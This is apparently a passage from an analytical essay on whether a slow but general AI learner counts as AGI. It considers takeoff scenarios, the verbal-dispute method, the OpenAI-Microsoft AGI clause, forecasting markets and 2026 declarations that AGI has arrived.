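*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains self-improvement using the first nuclear reactor, which illustrates the same point. In 1942, each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average.

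Slow learning can act like the late neutrons. If each new AI must work through an enormous amount of experience before it can help build its successor, the generations will be long unless the experience can be gathered very quickly. An early improvement in sample efficiency would then both make the next system better and make it arrive sooner.

### Progress where there is data

In the first scenario, AI improves mainly where developers have suitable training data, and its ability to handle unfamiliar problems improves slowly. This scenario assumes that a system's skills don't extend far beyond what it has practised, and that developers run short of general text, which one estimate puts between 2026 and 2032. A forecaster who described the scenario in 2026 gave only about a 20% chance that it would seriously slow AI progress.

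Developers would then have to choose which fields to collect data for. They would probably begin with AI research itself, and use the resulting systems to build simulators and automatic tests for other fields. Programming, mathematics and chip design would improve quickly, while work with few records and no clear measure of success would lag. In the toy model, each unit might be an occupation, and developers might be able to produce good exercises for 5 occupations a year. They would do the easy ones first, so progress across the whole economy could slow even while AI was transforming some fields.

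AI research could still speed up a great deal. The same forecaster imagined a company with an excellent team of AI assistants but no AI that could replace a senior researcher. After years of effort, the company might work ten times as fast, but this takeoff would be much slower than one in which AI takes over the research completely.

The early signs would be a widening gap between fields, and gains in each field soon after someone produced new training material for it. Evidence from late 2026 partly fits this pattern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But models that had failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games did far better without any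 new training once they could keep their own reasoning, so at least some of the unevenness came from how people were using the models.

A system that could find its own training material would also weaken the data limit. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had discovered itself. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks that were kept out of its training. But a command line is much easier to explore than a hospital. Stronger evidence against this scenario would be a model that explored one field and became better at a quite different one.

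### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel described to Ilya Sutskever a takeoff that needs no self-improvement. Copies of one model take jobs throughout the economy, and each learns its own job as a new employee would. The developer then merges what they have learned into a single model. That model could be an experienced surgeon, welder and tax lawyer all at once, which no person can be because people can't merge their minds. Patel thought it would in effect become superintelligent even if nobody improved how it learns.

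Patel assumed a model that learns as well as a person. Suppose such a model takes six months to learn a job and has one copy working in each of 1,000 occupations. If merging what the copies learn loses nothing, the model knows all 1,000 jobs after six months. A model that needs 2,500 times as much experience could learn them just as quickly with 2,500 copies in each occupation, or 2.5 million altogether, which is fewer than the number of nurses in the United States.

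The harder problem is finding employers for them. An employer can tolerate one new accountant who is useless for the first month, but wouldn't take on 2,500 of them. A slow learner therefore has to be worth paying for before it starts, so that it can learn from work that people would have paid for anyway. After that, more customers could bring more experience, which would improve the model and attract more customers. This scenario favours whichever company gets its systems into use first. It also depends on employers letting the developer learn from their private business, which many of them will resist.

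Sutskever expected rapid economic growth from the wide use of AI that learns quickly. He thought such AI would work very efficiently, but that the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds, so the rate of growth was hard to predict. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

If this kind of takeoff were beginning, a model would get better at a job between releases because its copies had been doing the job. Lessons from one customer's office would improve the work in another's, and companies would pull ahead because they had the most copies in use. In late 2026 the leading models usually did not change after release, and saved notes mostly helped the copy or the customer that wrote them. Developers do learn from the use of their products when they train the next version, but this way of pooling lessons is slow and relies on people.

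Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and colleagues at New York University developed a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen next. It can adjust after training when its predictions fail during planning. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that finds an object lighter than it expected. Pooling what many systems learn would also require a way to combine thousands of such adjustments without one damaging another.

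### A sudden jump

A slow learner could also spend years accumulating skills and then become a fast learner almost at once. Yudkowsky raised a version of this in 2008, when he thought computer hardware was so far ahead of the theory of AI that getting the theory right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". By late 2026, a team with a better learning method could use the existing models' knowledge, exercises, simulators and programming skill as well as the hardware. Its AI could therefore start with more knowledge than the AI in Hanson's description, which began knowing almost nothing.

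This scenario assumes that a single discovery can greatly improve learning with the chips and data people already have. Sutskever gave some reason to think that finding it might not take much computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips of the time. A small laboratory could therefore make the discovery, and a company with a thousand times as much hardware could then copy it.

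Patel's reply gives reason to expect a less sudden jump. The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-3 followed three years later, because people trusted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. AI engineers might shorten that delay, but someone would still have to pick the right idea out of many that worked in small tests. The improvements that made Atari programs hundreds of times more sample-efficient also came in steps. Hanson would expect this, since his later view, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, is that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

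As the toy model shows, the performance of existing systems would give little warning. Small experiments would give more. The clearest early sign would be a method that matched ordinary training with a tenth of the examples, and still did so in models ten and then a hundred times as large. Most promising methods fail at some point as models get larger, so each success would be informative.

Several well-known researchers were looking for such a method in late 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he and his colleagues have developed. He and Javed also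 think training on artificial data is a mistake, because the world is far more complicated than any simulator. If they are right, the data-limited scenario would run into trouble sooner and the reward for a new method would be greater.

The search is evidence that experts take the possibility seriously, but not that they are close. Judging by Epoch AI's test, AI probably couldn't yet make the discovery alone, so a jump in the next few months is less likely to come from AI working without people. The test provides little evidence about what Sutton, LeCun or somebody unknown might find.

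### When institutions set the pace

All these scenarios concern what AI can do, but its effects on the world may follow a different timetable. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This develops the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

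In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because regulators want to know whether a drug is safe. Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and eight to test. An AI that finds it in a day reduces the total from 12 years to about eight, and an AI ten times cleverer could hardly reduce it further. Whether the AI learned chemistry slowly or quickly therefore makes almost no difference to when patients get the drug.

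Kapoor and colleagues don't regard these delays as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and how regulators might change. Reform could speed up the effects of AI even if its abilities stayed the same. Conversely, hospitals, courts and schools might take years to catch up with a sudden jump in ability.

The argument is weaker inside AI companies. Most of a company's AI experiments don't need a regulator's approval, and the company has a strong incentive to reorganise its work around an AI that can run them. It can't speed up the construction of power stations or chip factories, but it may be able to improve its software greatly in the meantime. So AI research could accelerate for some time while most other work changed slowly. The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before is consistent with this.

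Under the institutional view, impressive abilities should make a modest difference to daily life at first. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI in much those terms, as underwhelming in daily use and frightening in its trajectory. Sutskever had noticed a similar gap in 2025, when models did very well on hard tests but had far less economic effect than he expected. He attributed this to the models themselves. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

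Slow organisations and poor learning can therefore produce the same disappointing results. Comparing different kinds of user would help to show which is responsible. A freelance programmer can adopt a new tool in an afternoon without anyone's approval, while a hospital may take two years to approve it. If freelancers gain a lot and hospitals gain little from the same model on similar tasks, the organisations are probably the obstacle. If freelancers also give up on the model after a month because it keeps repeating its mistakes, poor learning is more likely to be the problem.

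## What depends on whether the label is applied?

How a takeoff goes depends on how fast a system learns, what it already knows and how quickly people put it to use. Whether we call a slow general learner an AGI doesn't change any of these. But the label can matter when it appears in a contract, a bet or a law. Philosophers have a method for finding out how much of an argument is only about a word.

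### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while the man walks round the tree, and it keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are at every moment.

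In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. His test is to ban the expression and ask both sides whether they can still state part of their disagreement. If they can't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. For example, astronomers who stopped using the word "planet" would have little left to disagree about in the dispute over Pluto.

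When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with a new term for each side's definition. Let *AGI-broad* mean a system that can do or learn nearly everything people can, at any speed. Let *AGI-fast* mean a system that can do this and also learns from about as little experience as a person. Everyone can then agree that the slow general learner is AGI-broad and not AGI-fast, which ends the argument over breadth and speed but leaves other disagreements.

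| Claim that doesn't use the word "AGI" | Do people still disagree? |
|---|---|
| The slow general learner has very broad abilities | No |
| It needs far more experience than a person | No |
| A system like it could automate AI research | Yes |
| Fast learning would follow within a few years | Yes |
| Most paid work requires little learning on the job | Yes |
| "Intelligence" should mean efficient learning | Yes, but only about a word |

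The forecaster and the sceptic who argued in 2026 about slow learners improving themselves would still disagree if neither used the term "AGI", because they expected different things to happen.

Other disagreements would vanish. Suppose one person gives AGI a 70% chance by 2030 and another gives it 30%. If the first means AGI-broad and the second means AGI-fast, both may give AGI-broad a 70% chance and AGI-fast 30%, and so agree. Conversely, two people who both say "50% by 2032" might be expecting very different machines.

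The question about AI research is part of the argument over the label only for some people. Chalmers's rough test is whether settling the smaller question would also settle the larger one. Someone who uses "AGI" for whatever can start recursive self-improvement would accept the slow learner as an AGI after seeing it automate AI research. Someone who shares François Chollet's view of intelligence would be impressed but still say no. A disagreement over whether the slow learner is an AGI may therefore be factual or verbal, depending on what each person means by the term.

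*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the method is helpful but objects that it assumes we control what our words mean. Even if two researchers agree to say "AGI-broad", investors and judges will go on using "AGI". Chalmers accepts that a verbal question can have serious consequences, for instance when someone must decide whether a contract has been fulfilled.

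### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

The label used to matter to Microsoft because its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to press reports, the companies later agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Passing that test would depend on how much profit the systems could generate, regardless of how quickly they learned.

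In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI had declared a slow general learner to be AGI at the end of 2027, whether Microsoft kept those rights for the next three years could have depended on whether the panel thought AGI had to learn fast.

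The label no longer has this effect. Under the new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, calling a slow learner an AGI would neither end Microsoft's licence nor stop OpenAI's payments to it. The terms don't mention AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison read that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

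### Would a slow learner settle the bets?

Forecasting sites have to write down what counts as AGI, so their questions show what the label requires in practice. Metaculus, for example, asks when a "weakly general" AI will appear. A single system must pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), score at least 90% on a test of common sense, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

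The slow general learner can probably pass the first three tests on knowledge alone. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, but it can practise on any number of other mathematics problems. The game is harder. If the system needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person, it can learn in 100 hours only what a person learns in 2.4 minutes, which is barely enough to get used to the controls. So it fails unless it has already learned most of what it needs from other games. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives this condition as the reason the question was still open in 2025.

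Metaculus has another question, which people treat as the stronger version, about when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to develop really new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy it. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and this market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the system that satisfies the Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the stronger question is too weak, though very little was at stake. A slow general learner isn't rigid, since it does eventually gain new abilities, so the creator would have to decide whether gaining them slowly is enough to be called AGI.

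Some markets depend only on what a company announces. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists one that pays out if a company officially announces that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has a similar rule for OpenAI alone. Either market would pay out on such an announcement whether the system was a slow general learner or a program that only plays chess.

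At one point traders gave a 73% chance that some company would make such an announcement before 2031. The Information reports that Manifold's traders thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The two groups of traders differ, and their estimates may come from different months, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the suspicion that companies will announce AGI before most other people think it exists.

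### Who has said that AGI is here?

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who argued that language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the university, explains that they looked for breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They sorted the evidence into three levels:

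- ordinary conversation and basic literacy
- expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving problems at PhD level in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make

They thought the best models had reached the first two levels. They saw no reason to require the third of a machine, since we don't require it of individual people.

Chen and his colleagues regard speed and efficiency as things that general intelligence may produce, not as part of what it is. They also think that people who demand instant learning from AI are asking for more than we require of individual humans. Their view would include a slow general learner, but their point about instant learning doesn't show that any amount of slowness is acceptable. People take time to learn to drive, but they don't need 25,000 hours of lessons.

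Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August that for many tasks we can say we have achieved AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). He also said that the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is. "For many tasks" is an odd qualification, because the "general" in AGI is supposed to refer to the range of tasks. Huang cited Nvidia's perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Chollet replied that a perfect score on the public demonstration games isn't a perfect score on the benchmark.

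Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" and says OpenAI's standard for AGI is systems that are generally smarter than humans. His main evidence was that Astra can use a computer much as a person does, which he thought could mark the start of the "AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). But he presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

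A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman's remarks probably wouldn't settle the market on any company achieving AGI, because that market requires an official and explicit announcement.

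OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The company has its own test of such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't mean Astra did badly, but OpenAI did announce the AGI era without publishing the result most relevant to its own definition.

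| Declaration | Standard | Does the slow general learner meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | Yes |
| "Gordon", in *AGI is Here*, February | Can think, plan and attempt most human tasks | Yes |
| Huang, August | Success at many tasks | Yes |
| Brockman, September | Generally smarter than humans, able to use a computer like a person | Yes, unless "smarter" includes learning faster |

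None of these four declarations clearly requires fast learning. People who deny that AGI has arrived are more likely to mention it. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, concludes that the models of early 2026 fell short of four prominent definitions, and lists learning from more than about a week of experience among the things they did worse than almost all humans. That point has held up better than some of his other evidence. He also wrote that the best models couldn't match children at Pokémon, but GPT-5.6 finished a Pokémon game a few months later.

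### Proposals to replace the word

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term AGI. She compares AGI to a cloud. The term was useful from a distance, when every definition described something far beyond the AI of the time. Today's systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions but fall well short of others. Three people can now discuss AGI when one means an existing model with a few tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. Toner considers the word worse than useless in such cases, because the three people think they are discussing the same thing.

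Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" to predict a sudden change in how the world works, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. To predict a sudden change, she would name the milestone that is supposed to cause it. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and permanent job losses. Naming the milestone works well for the slow general learner, which might fully automate AI research years before it became as adaptable as humans. A government that was waiting for "AGI" might therefore prepare for the wrong milestone.

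Todd describes a more detailed set of milestones from the AI Futures group. An "Automated Coder" can replace all the programmers on an AI project, and a "Superhuman AI Researcher" can also automate the research. Later milestones include AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A slow learner could easily become an Automated Coder, but it might get no further without learning faster.

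Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect to reach it by building specialists, because a system with limited resources can't be the best at everything. For example, they say that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

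The new term proposed by Goldfeder and colleagues doesn't settle whether a slow learner qualifies. They set no minimum speed, so a system that could eventually surpass people at every task might satisfy the definition while scoring badly on the measure. They also don't specify which tasks count as useful, or whether "speed" means calendar time or the amount of experience needed. If it means calendar time, a slow learner with enough copies might count as fast. But they give a good reason to care about the label. A field's name for its goal influences what people build, and researchers who think of humans as the model of generality may spend their time imitating humans.

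A more modest change would be to report a system's breadth, learning efficiency and effects separately. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten of their scores, which would partly do this. We can see what separate reporting adds by comparing the slow general learner with a newcomer that has only a school education but learns ten times as efficiently as a person. The figures for their effects are made up.

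| What to report | Slow general learner | Fast newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth at release | Nearly every existing occupation | School subjects |
| Experience needed for a new skill, compared with a person | 2,500 times as much | A tenth as much |
| Share of a company's work it can do at release | 60% | 5% |
| Share a year later | 62% | 80% |

People would disagree about which of these systems is an AGI, and some would say both are. A company deciding whether to retrain its staff would learn much more from the table than from any of those opinions.

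### Is a vague word still useful?

Many useful words are vague. Toner gives love, justice and freedom as examples, and doesn't think vagueness is a fault if listeners understand roughly what the speaker means. "AGI" is also short and familiar. As Todd admits, the precise alternatives are much less catchy, and the one-phrase replacement "transformative AI" never caught on. A busy minister may listen to a warning about AGI but not to one about six separate milestones.

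Fewer people may know the term than this suggests. Todd cites figures suggesting that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and 10% of the public, know what the letters stand for. Toner recommends describing vivid events instead of using the term, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. People can understand such an event without knowing what AGI means, and it is much easier to check whether it has happened.

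Todd worries that if people hear that AGI has arrived and find that their lives are much the same, they will conclude that it was never a big deal. They may then ignore warnings about more capable systems. This is a reason not to call the slow general learner AGI if its effects turn out to be modest. But if it could automate AI research, withholding the label might make people complacent about it.

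AGI needs a more precise definition in a law than in a warning. Suppose a parliament requires an independent safety inspection before any company releases an AGI. If the courts decide that an AGI must learn fast, a company could release a slow learner without an inspection, even one that could automate AI research. A law that applied to any system able to do most of an AI laboratory's research would avoid this problem, but it might miss dangers that nobody had foreseen. Legislators could use the term "AGI" to state the law's purpose and let a regulator set and update the specific tests.

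Somebody would still have to choose those tests. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI can hasten or delay regulation and affect what companies are worth. He wants public institutions to be able to challenge and revise definitions they have adopted from industry. For a slow learner, they could do this simply by asking who decided how much practice the system may have before its test. If its developer decided, the system will probably look as good as a fast learner.
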